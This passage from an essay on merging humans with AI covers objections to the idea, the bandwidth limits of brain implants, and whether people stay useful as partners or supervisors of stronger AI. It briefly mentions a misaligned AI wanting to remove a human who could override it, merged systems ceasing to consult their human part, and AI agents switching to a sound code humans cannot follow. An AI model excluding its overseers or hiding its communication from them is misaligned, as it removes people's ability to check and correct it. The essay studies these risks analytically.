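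One objection to Agar's view is that ordinary life also changes what people value. Someone who loves parties may stop going to them after becoming a parent and not mind, and few people think this is a mistake. Agar can reply that parents still live a recognisably human life and that he does not object to moderate enhancement. This leaves a large grey area between moderate and radical enhancement, but most distinctions of this kind have one.

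Another objection is that not all human standards favour staying human. People value understanding, and some would give up a lot to know what a superhuman mind could know. Chalmers seems to be one of them, since he would rather be the peer of superhuman AI than its inferior. Agar's argument gives such people a reason to consider what they would lose, but it can't show that they would lose more than they gain.

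The argument is that the lives of enhanced beings might not be good for us, even if they are good for those beings. This is a reason not to seek merger for its own sake. It is a weaker objection to merging to escape domination, because humans under a hostile AI might also lose friendship and mountaineering.

### Torres's charge of extinction

In Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* (2026), Émile Torres, a philosopher who writes about human extinction, calls Altman a "pro-extinctionist", meaning someone who thinks humanity should go extinct by giving way to posthumans. *The personal identity dilemma for transhumanism* (2024) uses "posthuman" for beings so radically enhanced that they are no longer unambiguously human by current standards.

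Altman wants humans and superintelligent AI to form one team. Torres argues that an AI can't become a biological human, so humans would have to become digital, and digital minds wouldn't belong to our species. Torres concludes that humanity would go extinct in Altman's best case as well as in his worst, in which AI kills everyone.

The weak step in the argument is the inference that if humans and machines become one team, they become one kind of being. A shepherd and a dog can work as a team without either turning into the other. Altman also counts much milder arrangements as merging, but Torres thinks he means something far more radical. Altman's plan to have his own brain uploaded is some evidence for this. Torres also quotes him as hoping that "the insane sci-fi future comes true for all of us", and takes this to mean that everyone becomes a disembodied mind. The words could mean that,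 but they could also mean cheap energy and travel to Mars.

The charge fits some other advocates better. According to The Nation (2026), the Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly sees digital minds as a welcome next stage in the evolution of the cosmos, and imagines different intelligences competing for resources until the best one wins. Olson, in *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, describes the movement's ultimate goal as freeing us from the limits of being human, ideally by making us entirely non-biological. People who hold these views would probably accept that they want *Homo sapiens* to give way to something else, but would deny that this is bad.

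Supporters of merging can reply that a species may change without anyone dying. Biologists call it "pseudoextinction" when a species disappears because its descendants have changed enough to count as a new one. Suppose that everyone alive chooses Dave's procedure, that it works, and that they all later leave their bodies behind and survive that too. No members of *Homo sapiens* would be left, but nobody would have died. If AI killed everyone, about eight billion people would die. Both cases are extinctions in the biological sense, but the peaceful one lacks nearly everything that makes extinction terrible. Turner and Schneider report that transhumanists think our species is in a comparatively early phase and have always said enhancement should be optional.

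This is a good reply if people would survive the procedure. Torres compares Altman to a surgeon who tells a patient that an operation is the only way to make sure of dying young. The comparison assumes that the patient dies. If Schneider's fears are justified, everyone who has the procedure would die, and their replacements would report that it had gone well. How bad the extinction would be therefore depends largely on which view of personal identity is correct.

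The reply also holds only if everyone agrees to merge. Torres would refuse to upload, and expects most people either to refuse or never to get the chance. If those people died out because merged beings had left them no room, they would have gone extinct in the ordinary sense. Even if everyone agreed and survived, Agar's argument gives a reason to think that they would have lost something, because distinctively human goods would no longer be good for anyone.

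### Which forms of merger put survival in doubt

Constant use of a chatbot leaves the brain in place, and so does a device that only reads brain signals. Arbaugh's implant records signals from his motor cortex, and none of the theories that disagree about Dave's fate gives any reason to think that Arbaugh is a different man from the one who went into surgery. The operation could injure him, but that is an ordinary medical risk. Torres's charge doesn't apply to these forms of merging either, since a man who moves a cursor by thought is still a member of *Homo sapiens*.

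Write access to the brain raises the question in a mild form. A device that restores sight does not change its owner's memories or character. But Erler and Müller mention military interest in using brain stimulation to regulate emotions such as fear, and a soldier who could no longer feel fear might become a noticeably different person. On a psychological view, how far he had survived would depend on how much else about him changed. Drugs and head injuries already raise the same question, because they too can change a person's character.

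Turner and Schneider advise supplementing brain tissue rather than replacing it. This protects people well if they are their brains, but less well if they are their memories and characters. In Kurzweil's version of merger, the original brain could remain healthy while supplying only a millionth of the system's thinking, and the person's old concerns might have very little influence on what the system did. Turner and Schneider accept that a radical enough supplement might also be incompatible with the person's survival.

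Gradual replacement and uploading fully raise the question of whether the successor would be us, and they are the forms of merging that Torres's charge fits. Scanning a brain and destroying it is the riskiest form, because even many people who are optimistic about Dave think it would kill him. Yet gradual replacement and uploading are the only forms that would free people from the slow biological brain, so people who want to match superhuman AI would probably have to risk not surviving the change.

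## Whether a brain link could carry enough, soon enough

A brain implant leaves the brain in place, so it avoids most of the doubts about whether the person would survive the merger. It is also the closest form of merger that anyone has tried in people. Whether it could help people match AI depends on how much information it could carry and how soon it would be ready.

### What implants do now

Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes, according to McGill's *2026 Annual Report*. The company measures cursor control by having people click on targets in a grid. They score more bits per second when the grid has more targets and when they click correctly more often. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), which collects the company's announcements, reports that an able-bodied person with a mouse averages 8 to 10 bits per second. Several Neuralink participants have reached that range, and one passed 10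 in his first week. Some have typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements that stand for letters. These are the company's own figures, and they describe its best performers.

The best-known complication happened to Arbaugh, the first recipient. Most of the threads in his brain pulled out of place, which left about 15% of his electrodes working. Neuralink says it then made changes, that the signal was better in 18 of the next 20 participants, and that its device has caused no serious adverse events. This is encouraging, but the company had only 21 participants when it published those results in January 2026. Even if the true risk of a serious complication were 13%, a group that small would have none about one time in twenty.

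University researchers have published stronger evidence on speech. In *A High-Performance Speech Neuroprosthesis* (2023), Willett and colleagues described a woman with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells that control movement. A computer decoded signals from her cortex as she tried to speak, producing 62 words a minute. With a vocabulary of 125,000 words, it got about 24% of them wrong. BrainGate, a consortium of universities and hospitals, has since reported on a man with ALS who used its implant at home for nearly two years. The implant correctly decoded over 99% of the words he tried to say, with no researchers present, according to Paradromics' *Preclinical Research and Neural Signal Stability*.

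Paradromics, which makes a rival implant, reports that its device collected more than 200 bits per second in animal tests, with a delay of 56 milliseconds. The company says this is 10 to 20 times the rate Neuralink and BrainGate have shown in clinical trials, and 100 to 200 times the rate Synchron has reported, which would put Synchron at one or two bits per second. The comparison overstates Paradromics's advantage, because a person in a trial has to decide what to do and then do it, whereas the Paradromics test measured only how much information the device could get from neurons.

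All these devices read from the brain, and writing to it is less advanced. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* page lists human studies of device control and speech as active and one of sight as upcoming. The company has put its visual implant in a blind cat. Other groups have written to human brains for years. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) mentions stimulators that treat epilepsy and Parkinson's disease, and electrodes that gave the user of a robotic arm a sense of touch. These devices produce sensations or interrupt abnormal activity, which is very far from giving someone an idea. Hundreds of blind people also have useless or failing eye implants that nobody can repair because the makers went out of business, according to The Intrinsic Perspective's *Neuralink's grand vision isn't scientifically supported*.

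### Merge Labs and Subsense

Electrodes detect only the neurons near them, and today's go at most a few millimetres into the brain. Pushing them deeper risks damaging tissue and leaving scars that weaken the signal. Merge Labs therefore wants to use ultrasound, which can travel many centimetres through the brain. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans* reports that ultrasound can pick out details about a tenth of a millimetre across. A block of cortex that size still holds dozens of neurons, and ultrasound alone gives only an indirect picture of what they are doing. Merge Labs plans to add proteins that attach to neurons and make their activity detectable by ultrasound.

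Merge Labs hasn't said how it would get the proteins into the brain. It would presumably use gene therapy, but no current gene therapy spreads widely enough, and a dose for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. The ultrasound hardware also needs breakthroughs to become small and powerful enough. The company has raised $252 million in seed funding but has no device that can cover the whole brain, and Alex Blania, a co-founder, says the work "will probably take many years". Before founding it, he and Altman consulted experts across the field, and Blania says they concluded that no existing approach would lead to what they wanted. Blania competes with the companies he was judging, but he also wants merger to succeed, so he had no reason to exaggerate how far away it is.

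Subsense, which Kurzweil advises, plans to send charged nanoparticles into the brain through the nose. A cap containing magnetic coils would then use the particles to read from neurons or stimulate them. The company has raised $27 million and is experimenting on mice. At the event where it announced Kurzweil's appointment, it showed a non-working mock-up of the cap. Oreskovic describes the technology as years away, if it ever leaves the laboratory.

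### How much people can say in a second

Musk wants a faster link because he thinks that typing with thumbs makes people too slow for AI to bother with. Someone who types 40 words a minute, at six characters a word including the space, produces four characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information, so the person sends roughly 4 bits per second. The same calculation gives 15 bits per second for speech at 150 words a minute. *Considerations on Classical and Quantum Bits* gives a range of 1.0 to 1.5 bits per letter for English text, and the higher value would raise these rates to 6 and 22.5 bits per second.

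Musk is right that typing is slow, but anyone who can speak can already dictate almost four times as fast. An implant would have to be much faster than speech to change anyone's relationship with AI.

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, doubt that a brain link could carry enough information. They estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second, whatever people are doing. To get this figure, they count the different actions a person could have taken in a given time, ignoring differences that don't matter to the task, such as how hard a typist hits each key. A choice between two equally likely actions is one bit, and a choice among about a thousand is ten.

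This might only measure the speed of fingers and tongues, so they looked at activities in which people take in information before having to act on it. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 2<sup>65</sup> possible arrangements, so the competitor has to take in 65 bits. In one record attempt this took about 5.5 seconds, or 12 bits per second, and solving the cube took about 7 seconds more. If the hands were the main limit, studying the cube should have been much faster than solving it. In another contest, people memorise the order of a shuffled pack of cards and recall it after a five-minute wait. The 2018 record holder took 12.74 seconds to memorise the order, which contains about 226 bits.

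| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Typing at 40 words a minute | 4 |
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 5 |
| Playing Tetris at a high level | 7 |
| Typing at 120 words a minute | 10 |
| Playing StarCraft professionally | 10 |
| Neuralink's faster cursor users | about 10 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 12 |
| Speaking at 150 words a minute | 15 |
| Memorising a pack of cards | 18 |
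| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking, averaged over 17 languages | 39 |

The two figures for speech differ because the higher one comes from counting syllables and takes less account of how predictable language is. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, say that such estimates are accurate only to about an order of magnitude. So 10 bits per second is a convenient round figure, and 50 would be defensible for some tasks. But even 50 would be a tiny fraction of what the senses take in, which is about a billion bits per second.

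At 10 bits per second, someone who worked without pause for eight hours would produce 288,000 bits, or about 48,000 words of English. After Neuralink's second implant, Musk predicted rates of 100 and then 1,000 bits per second, and perhaps a megabit within five years, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*. At a megabit per second, the implant could send that day's output in under a third of a second.

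Musk reasoned that Arbaugh had done so well with 10 to 15% of his electrodes that many more electrodes should allow enormously higher speeds. Arbaugh had reached 9.51 bits per second with 15% of them active, according to ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?*. If speed rose in proportion to the number of active electrodes, a full set should give over 60 bits per second. Neuralink says that later participants have better signals, but the best result among them in its January report was just over 10. One would expect this if the person, rather than the device, were starting to limit speed, but it is weak evidence because it compares different people and clicking on a grid may have its own speed limit.

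Musk has also stated a much more modest aim. In January 2024 he wished that Stephen Hawking could have communicated faster than a speed typist or an auctioneer, according to Axios' *How Elon Musk's Neuralink brain chip got approval for a human trial* (2024). An auctioneer speaking 250 words a minute produces about 25 bits per second. Neuralink could reach that rate, far below a megabit per second, and doing so would transform the lives of people who can't speak.

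### Replies to the 10-bit estimate

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, called the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. But he pointed out that it leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip, and that including them would give a vastly higher rate. New Savanna (2024) quotes his remarks from *The New York Times*.

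Matt Angle of Paradromics quantifies this objection in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*. He imagines recording the positions of 14 groups of joints ten times a second, with ten possible positions for each group. Each position takes about 3.3 bits to specify, so describing the body's posture takes about 465 bits per second. This overstates how much a person decides, because joints don't move independently and people don't choose the angle of each knee ten times a second as they walk. But it does show that a link meant to restore natural movement may need to carry far more than 10 bits per second.

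Angle also explains why a slow message can need a fast device. A speed camera has to take a detailed photograph to read a number plate, although the plate is only a few characters long. Similarly, an implant may have to record a great deal of neural activity to find the few bits that matter. People also want more from their bodies than completed tasks. A blind person who hears a description of the Grand Canyon learns the important facts about it but doesn't get the experience of seeing it.

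These are good reasons to build better implants for people with disabilities, as Angle's company is trying to do, but they don't support merger as a way to keep up with AI. Angle himself writes that the low rate seems to "upend" the idea that people could transcend their limits if their brains had better connections. If Zheng and Meister are right, he says, our minds limit our bodies.

Paradromics' *Why Brain Speed Doesn't Limit BCI Potential* makes the bolder claim that if conscious decisions really ran at 10 bits per second, people couldn't manage even simple daily tasks. But Zheng and Meister distinguish an "outer brain", which handles fast signals from the senses and to the muscles, from an "inner brain", which handles the few bits needed to choose what to do. A pianist's outer brain can control ten fingers while the inner brain decides to play the next phrase more softly. Their estimate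 concerns only the inner brain, which is what would have to take part in a superhuman AI's thinking.

AI systems have no such limit when they communicate with one another. Xie and Alanwar describe a demonstration from early 2025 in which two voice agents spoke English until each had confirmed that the other was an AI, then switched to a modem-like sound code that no human listener could follow. A person with an implant could perhaps receive the code, but would still have to understand it.

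### Bostrom on the brain as the bottleneck

In his discussion of brain links in chapter 2 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom argues that human intelligence is limited by how quickly the brain can extract meaning from data, so feeding data in faster would help little. People already take in data quickly through their eyes. Each eye sends the brain roughly ten million bits per second, and a large area of cortex is devoted to interpreting them. A student can see every word on a page of physics and still struggle to understand it.

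Bostrom argues that it would be hard to send meanings directly to the brain, without words or pictures for it to interpret, because brains don't store ideas in a standard format. Each person's neurons represent a concept such as "inflation" differently, depending on what that person has learned. A device would have to translate between the machine's format and each brain's, and nobody knows how to do that. Bostrom also thinks that healthy people could get most of the benefits of an implant from ordinary screens and keyboards, without risking infection or bleeding in the brain.

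Neuralink has some evidence that brains aren't completely idiosyncratic. Its engineers adapted a decoder developed for its ninth participant for use by its second, leaving 99% of the settings unchanged. It worked better than the second participant's existing decoder, according to The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours*. But the decoder was for moving a cursor. All healthy people learn to move their hands through much the same space, while no two people have learned the same things about an abstract idea such as inflation, so translating abstract ideas will probably be harder.

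Another possible reply is that the brain could learn to do the translating itself, much as Russell thought it might learn to use extra memory. This is the best hope for a useful link, and nobody has shown that it fails. But even if it works, learning takes time, and the brain would still have to think, however good its memory. Jiang also doubts that physical skills could be uploaded. A pianist's skill depends on the size of her hands, the strength of her muscles and years of correcting mistakes, so copying her brain activity into someone with different hands would not make that person a pianist. Jiang leaves open whether factual knowledge could be written directly into the brain.

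### Information that behaviour never expresses

Zheng and Meister measure behaviour, so their estimate can't rule out a faster stream of thought that never reaches behaviour. Jiang mostly agrees with them but accepts that the size of any such stream is an open empirical question. A device that recorded from the whole brain might pick up plans, doubts and half-formed ideas that people have no time to put into words.

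Brain implants can detect some of what people think but don't say. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues, 2025) showed that imagined speech produces activity in motor cortex similar to that of attempted speech. The implant could decode general sentences that people only imagined saying. During tasks such as counting, it also picked up some inner speech that participants had not been asked to communicate, and the researchers developed ways to prevent this. Inner speech is still a sequence of words, though. Decoding it saves the effort of moving the mouth and may make conversation a little faster, but it doesn't reveal a stream of thought that runs thousands of times faster than talking.

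Emotions and hunches are more promising. Jiang lists error signals, shifts of attention, fatigue and competing plans among the things a better device could detect. Suppose an AI shows a hospital manager a plan for reorganising the wards, and she feels uneasy before she can say why. A link could signal the AI to slow down at that moment, before she had anything to type. This might make people noticeably better at supervising AI. But the signal would carry little information. It would show that something was wrong with the plan but not what, and the manager would have to work that out at her usual speed.

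Much of the brain's other hidden activity is of little use for a merger. The visual cortex, for example, handles a lot of detail about what a person sees, but an AI could get the same detail from a camera on the person's glasses.

It is also unclear which hidden signals count as the person's own view. While someone chooses a word, their brain may activate several candidates before they settle on one. An implant that sent all of them would be faster, but it would attribute to people things they had decided not to say. Jiang argues that decoded activity counts as someone's communication only if they can recognise it and confirm that they mean it. Confirmation is slow because it takes attention. Software can help by predicting what the person wants to say and letting them approve a whole paragraph at once, but then most of the paragraph comes from the software.

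Jiang therefore expects diminishing returns. Early improvements in implants will help a lot because they bypass damaged nerves and reduce errors, but later ones will be limited by how fast people form and approve their thoughts. He offers some evolutionary evidence that this speed is hard to change. Mammal brains have grown several thousandfold in volume, yet their main rhythms have kept similar frequencies, possibly because the brain has to stay in time with muscles whose basic chemistry has hardly changed. This explanation is speculative, but if it is right, the pace of thought evolved to suit the body, and a link that bypassed the body wouldn't change it.

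Ten bits per second is still useful. It is enough to choose among a thousand options every second, and a company director steers thousands of employees with much less. This works if the employees understand the director's aims and want to carry them out, and a fast connection can't guarantee either.

### The two timetables

Neuralink got permission for its first human trial in May 2023. That month, a neurotechnology strategist told STAT (*Neuralink can now study its brain implant in humans*, 2023) that the company was almost two decades behind its peers in putting a device in a person. In November 2026, Neuralink got permission for what it calls the first pivotal trial of an implantable brain-computer interface in the US. By these figures, the field took more than 20 years to get from its first human users to a pivotal trial.

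The pivotal trial will follow participants for about 24 months, according to Takvim's *Sadece düşünerek bilgisayar kullanacaklar*, and Neuralink hasn't announced how many people it wants to enroll. If it operated on the last of them at the end of 2027, the follow-up would finish at the end of 2029, and regulators would then review the results. They might accept earlier data, but approval around 2030 seems a reasonable guess if the trial goes well. Approval would cover people with severe paralysis. A healthy person has much more to lose from brain surgery and less to gain, so selling the implant for enhancement would require new safety evidence.

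Neuralink's own plans are faster. Social Capital reports a target of 10,000 implants a year by 2030, and McGill reports that the company intends to go from 1,024 channels to more than 25,000 by 2028. Even 25,000 channels would be only about one for every three million neurons in the brain. The company has also missed earlier targets. ElonX's *Neuralink statistics* reports that Neuralink told investors in 2023 to expect 38 users by the end of 2025 and 117 by the end of 2026. It had 19 at the end of 2025 and was reporting "30+" by late November 2026.

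Forecasts for AI vary much more. In 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over most AI research during 2027, though they thought this might well take longer. Kurzweil expects human-level AI in 2029. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) combined answers from 2,778 researchers and got a 50% chance that machines could outperform people at every task by 2047. The survey was done in 2023, and AI has advanced quickly since, so 2047 may now look late.

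If either of the earlier dates is roughly right, brain links will not be ready. At best, thousands of paralysed people will be controlling computers about as fast as other people do with a mouse, but no one will have a link that lets them share in an AI's reasoning.

The survey's date leaves more time, but the schedule would still be tight. Neuralink took ten years from its founding to its pivotal trial, using electrodes that other groups had already tested in people. Merge Labs is relying on technology that doesn't yet exist. If it got that technology to work and took as long as Neuralink, it would start a pivotal trial in about 2036 and might have approval for patients by 2040. Healthy people would get the device later.

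AI could shorten this schedule. It already decodes speech from neurons, and more capable systems might design the proteins that Merge Labs needs or find a way to deliver them. But those systems would also speed up AI research, which has fewer compulsory delays. An AI laboratory can test a new training method in days, while researchers must follow patients for two years to learn whether an implant is safe for that long. Governments could allow shorter trials in an emergency, at some risk to the people who had the surgery.

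For merger to come first, superhuman AI would therefore have to be decades away, or governments would have to delay it for about that long. Engineers would have to reach most of the brain without major surgery, and regulators would have to let healthy people use the device. Brains would also have to contain much more usable thought than behaviour reveals, or be able to learn to think with attached machinery. More money and a slower AI industry would help with the engineering and the trials, but they can't change how much thought a brain has to transmit. If Zheng and Meister's estimate also holds for thoughts that people never express, even a perfect implant would let people communicate with AI only about as fast as they can by talking.

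## Whether the human part would still contribute once AI is stronger

Even a slow link to an AI would be useful if the person had something valuable to send over it, just as a doctor who phones a specialist may need only one sentence of advice. But the specialist has to know something the doctor doesn't, and some critics of merger expect that people will eventually have no such knowledge to offer an AI.

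### The bottleneck argument

In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy imagines a passenger telling a self-driving car to stop. A car under "explicit" control stops at once, even in the middle of a highway. Under "implicit" control it pulls over where it is safe, and under "aligned" control it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under "delegated" control it takes the passenger to the gym without waiting for an order, because the exercise would do them good. Yampolskiy then considers a fifth arrangement, in which the human and the AI are a single entity.

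Yampolskiy accepts that a cyborg might have advantages at first, when the AI is good at only a few things. But AI keeps improving and the brain doesn't, so the person eventually becomes "nothing but a bottleneck". He expects the combined system to end up excluding the person from its decisions, either openly or by not waiting for them.

The bottleneck argument applies even if the AI has no goals of its own. A merged person who wanted to win a contract or cure a disease might stop consulting their own brain because it kept slowing the work. This differs from the safety argument, which is that a misaligned AI would want to get rid of a human who could override it.

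Yampolskiy claims both that the brain would be too slow and that it would have nothing of value to offer. He needs both claims because being slow doesn't make a contributor useless. People will wait a week for an expert who knows something nobody else does. Similarly, if the brain were slow but still had something to add, a merged system would be worse off without it.

He also assumes that the brain's ability stays constant. In a footnote he allows that genetic enhancement or uploading might change this, but says that either would replace humanity with essentially a different species. Whether or not he is right about that, neither exception applies to attaching an implant to an ordinary brain.

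niplav describes the same change as a switch in which part holds the other back. While the AI is weaker than people at a task, improving the AI improves the pair. Once it is stronger, the person limits the pair, partly because they think slowly and partly because someone has to translate the AI's increasingly alien concepts into human ones. The Conversation made a similar point in 2017 in reply to Musk, comparing brain-machine systems to factories where automation creates some local jobs and further automation then removes them.

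### Licklider's interim

The modern case for partnership with machines has, from the start, come with the idea that the partnership would be temporary. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) hoped that human brains and computers would soon be coupled "very tightly". He compared them to the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, which cannot live without each other.

In 1957, Licklider recorded how he spent his working day and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time was spent getting into a position to think, by looking things up, calculating and plotting graphs. To compare six experiments, he spent several hours converting figures and then a few seconds looking at the result. He wanted computers to do the clerical work while people chose the goals, formed the hypotheses and judged the answers.

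Licklider thought symbiosis was "probably not the ultimate paradigm" and was willing to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. A study group working on Air Force problems had estimated that machines would not do much military problem-solving by themselves until 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500". He said people would set the goals "at least in the early years".

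The partnership between people and computers has lasted well beyond 1980, which is a reason to be wary of predictions that it is about to end. Still, the division of labour has changed a lot. Licklider assigned people to formulate hypotheses and machines to test them, and AI systems now do some of both.

He also described some large military systems of his day whose designers had aimed for full automation and fallen short, leaving human operators to do whatever the machines couldn't. He wrote that the operators were there "more to help than to be helped". A merged person could end up in the same position, even with a very good connection to the machine.

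### A model of speed

If a computer had done all of Licklider's clerical work instantly, the remaining 15% of his work would still have taken him as long as before, so he would have finished at most 1/0.15, or about 6.7, times as fast. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law, and it applies to any team in which one member is much slower than the other.

Suppose that a task takes a person 100 hours. In a merged pair the person does 10% of it, and the AI does the other 90% a hundred times as fast as the person would. The person's part takes 10 hours and the AI's part takes 0.9 hours, so the pair finishes in 10.9 hours:

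1 / (0.10 + 0.90/100) = 9.2 times as fast as the person alone.

An implant that doubles the person's speed cuts their part to five hours, and the pair becomes 16.9 times as fast. But if the AI can also do the person's part at its usual speed, it finishes the whole task in one hour, 100 times as fast. The gap widens as the AI improves:

| Speed of the AI | Pair | Pair with human speed doubled | AI alone |
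|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times human | 5.3 | 7.1 | 10 |
| 100 times human | 9.2 | 16.9 | 100 |
| 1,000 times human | 9.9 | 19.6 | 1,000 |

However fast the AI gets, the first pair can work at most 10 times as fast as the person alone, and the second at most 20 times as fast.

More generally, let *h* be the person's share of the task, *k* the factor by which an implant speeds them up, and *a* the speed of the AI. The pair's speed as a fraction of the AI's speed alone is

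1 / ((1 − *h*) + *h* × *a*/*k*).

For a given share of the work, only the ratio *a*/*k* matters. If an implant doubles the person's speed and the AI then doubles its own, the pair is back where it started relative to the AI. niplav makes this objection informally, saying a constant-factor advantage isn't very reassuring. To hold their place, people would have to keep speeding up at the same rate as AI, and a better link to the same brain can't make that possible indefinitely.

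In this model, people can avoid being replaced in two ways. One is to be necessary. If the AI can't do the person's 10% at all, it never finishes alone, and the pair's speed of 9.2 is the best available. The person is still the slowest part of the system, but that doesn't show the system could do without them, and because they are scarce, they could charge a great deal for their time.

The other option is for the person to do less of the work. If the person's share falls from 10% to 1%, the pair becomes 50 times as fast as the person alone, and at 0.1% it becomes 91 times as fast. A merged pair can therefore almost keep up with a pure AI if the person does almost none of the work. The person's contribution might still be important, like that of a director who makes one decision a month, but it has to be important enough to justify the delay.

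### A model of accuracy

A slow person could be worth waiting for if they corrected more of the AI's mistakes than they introduced. Suppose an AI gets 950 of 1,000 cases right, and a human reviewer checks them all. The reviewer corrects 20 of the 50 errors but also overrules the AI in 28 cases where it was right. Together they get 942 cases right, eight fewer than the AI alone.

Let *p* be the share of cases the AI gets right, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *s* the share of its right answers that the reviewer spoils. The reviewer improves accuracy only if

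*c* × (1 − *p*) > *s* × *p*.

In the example, the reviewer corrects 40% of the AI's errors and spoils about 3% of its right answers. If the AI were right only 90% of the time, the same reviewer would correct 40 errors and spoil about 27 right answers in every 1,000, a net gain. At 95%, the reviewer spoils more answers than they correct. At 99%, a reviewer who still caught 40% of the errors would have to spoil fewer than four of the 990 right answers to improve the results. So people whose judgement stays the same can go from helping to hurting just because the AI has improved.

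This condition counts all mistakes equally. A reviewer who spoils 28 film recommendations but stops 20 fatal prescriptions has done more good than harm, despite causing more mistakes than they prevented. People may be worth keeping as a check on rare disasters even when they lower the average score, as long as they can recognise the disasters.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) derives a related condition for a person who takes advice from an AI. The pair can outperform either one alone only if an improving AI becomes good enough to help the person before it becomes good enough to replace them. The range of AI ability in which the pair does better narrows as the overlap between the person and the AI grows.

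Close forms of merger could make the human less useful as a second opinion, which is valuable because it comes from someone who might make different mistakes. In Musk's vision, the AI's thoughts would feel like the person's own, so the person would have little reason to question them and might come to share the AI's blind spots over time. A person who kept some distance from the AI might be more useful to it.

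Even people who judge independently of the AI may have few corrections to make. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that AI was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of test items. A perfect method of choosing between their answers would therefore have added 8.9 percentage points to the AI's accuracy. Simply combining the two sets of judgements added 0.4 points.

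### From chess to meta-analysis

For a while, chess was the favourite example of a successful partnership between people and machines. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and Kasparov then promoted a form of chess in which each player could consult a computer. In 2005 two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament against grandmasters who also had computers. Their skill lay largely in running the programs and deciding which to trust. So people could still improve a machine's play for some years after a machine had beaten the best of them. That advantage has largely gone, because chess programs are now so strong that a person who overrules one usually chooses a worse move.

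Chess might be unusual, since it has fixed rules and a clear winner. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments on a wider range of tasks. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, and each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper compares results using Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, where 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

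The human–AI pairs did much better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). On average, using only the stronger of the two would have produced better results.

The average combines gains and losses. Pairs did better than either the person or the AI alone when the person was the better of the two (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). In one set of experiments, people alone identified 81% of bird pictures correctly and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. In a similar experiment on detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was again 73% accurate, but people alone were only 55% accurate, and together they reached 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

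This fits the bottleneck argument well, but the evidence has gaps. About 85% of the results came from tasks in which people chose among fixed options. In tasks that involved creating something, such as text or an image, human-AI pairs did slightly better than either alone, though the gain could have been due to chance. In over 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision, and only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. The analysis also left out any task that neither people nor AI could do alone, which is where a partnership might be most valuable.

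*Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023, they found no overall effect in either direction. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated update from the same research programme, doesn't suggest that newer AI makes a better partner. Human-AI pairs still did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), but they fell further short of the better of the two working alone than before (*g* = −0.35). Only 171 of the comparisons included a test of the AI alone, against 1,955 that compared pairs with unaided people. Most of this research therefore shows that AI helps people, but doesn't test whether people help the AI.

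A fairer objection is that the participants had no chance to get good at working with AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that most had overlooked features that help people learn, such as telling them whether their answers were right. Studies that gave this feedback tended to show better teamwork. Explanations from the AI were associated with gains when people also got feedback, and with losses when they didn't. The paper calls the overall difference tentative, but it makes sense, because people can't learn when to overrule an adviser without finding out when the adviser was wrong. A merged person would have years to learn this, but the lessons would go out of date if the AI changed much in the meantime.

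### Doctors and other supervisors

In medicine, the design of a partnership between humans and AI can matter a lot. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial that gave 50 physicians up to six written diagnostic cases each. Those who could use a language model had a median score of 76%, and those with ordinary resources had 74%, a difference that could easily have been chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the group without it, yet access to it barely improved the physicians' scores.

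*From Tool to Teammate* reports a trial in which 70 clinicians worked with an AI in a more structured way. The clinician and the AI each assessed the case, and the AI then summarized where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first averaged 85%, those who gave their own first averaged 82%, and those with ordinary resources averaged 75%. So a better procedure let clinicians benefit from the AI. But the AI alone scored 90%, not significantly different from the clinicians working with it, and there was no sign that they improved on its performance.

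In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on tasks relevant to supervising AI for safety. People and AI made different enough mistakes that combining their judgements well had considerable promise. But people with AI help corrected the AI's errors less often, even when their overall accuracy rose. The methods the researchers tried for combining judgements were, on average, little better than the more accurate source alone.

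A person's accuracy can therefore rise even as they catch fewer of the AI's mistakes. If an assistant persuades someone to accept 50 more of its right answers and 10 more of its wrong ones, the person is right more often overall but misses 10 more errors that they were there to catch. An implant that made the AI's advice quicker and more natural to accept could easily have the same effect.

### What happened to code review

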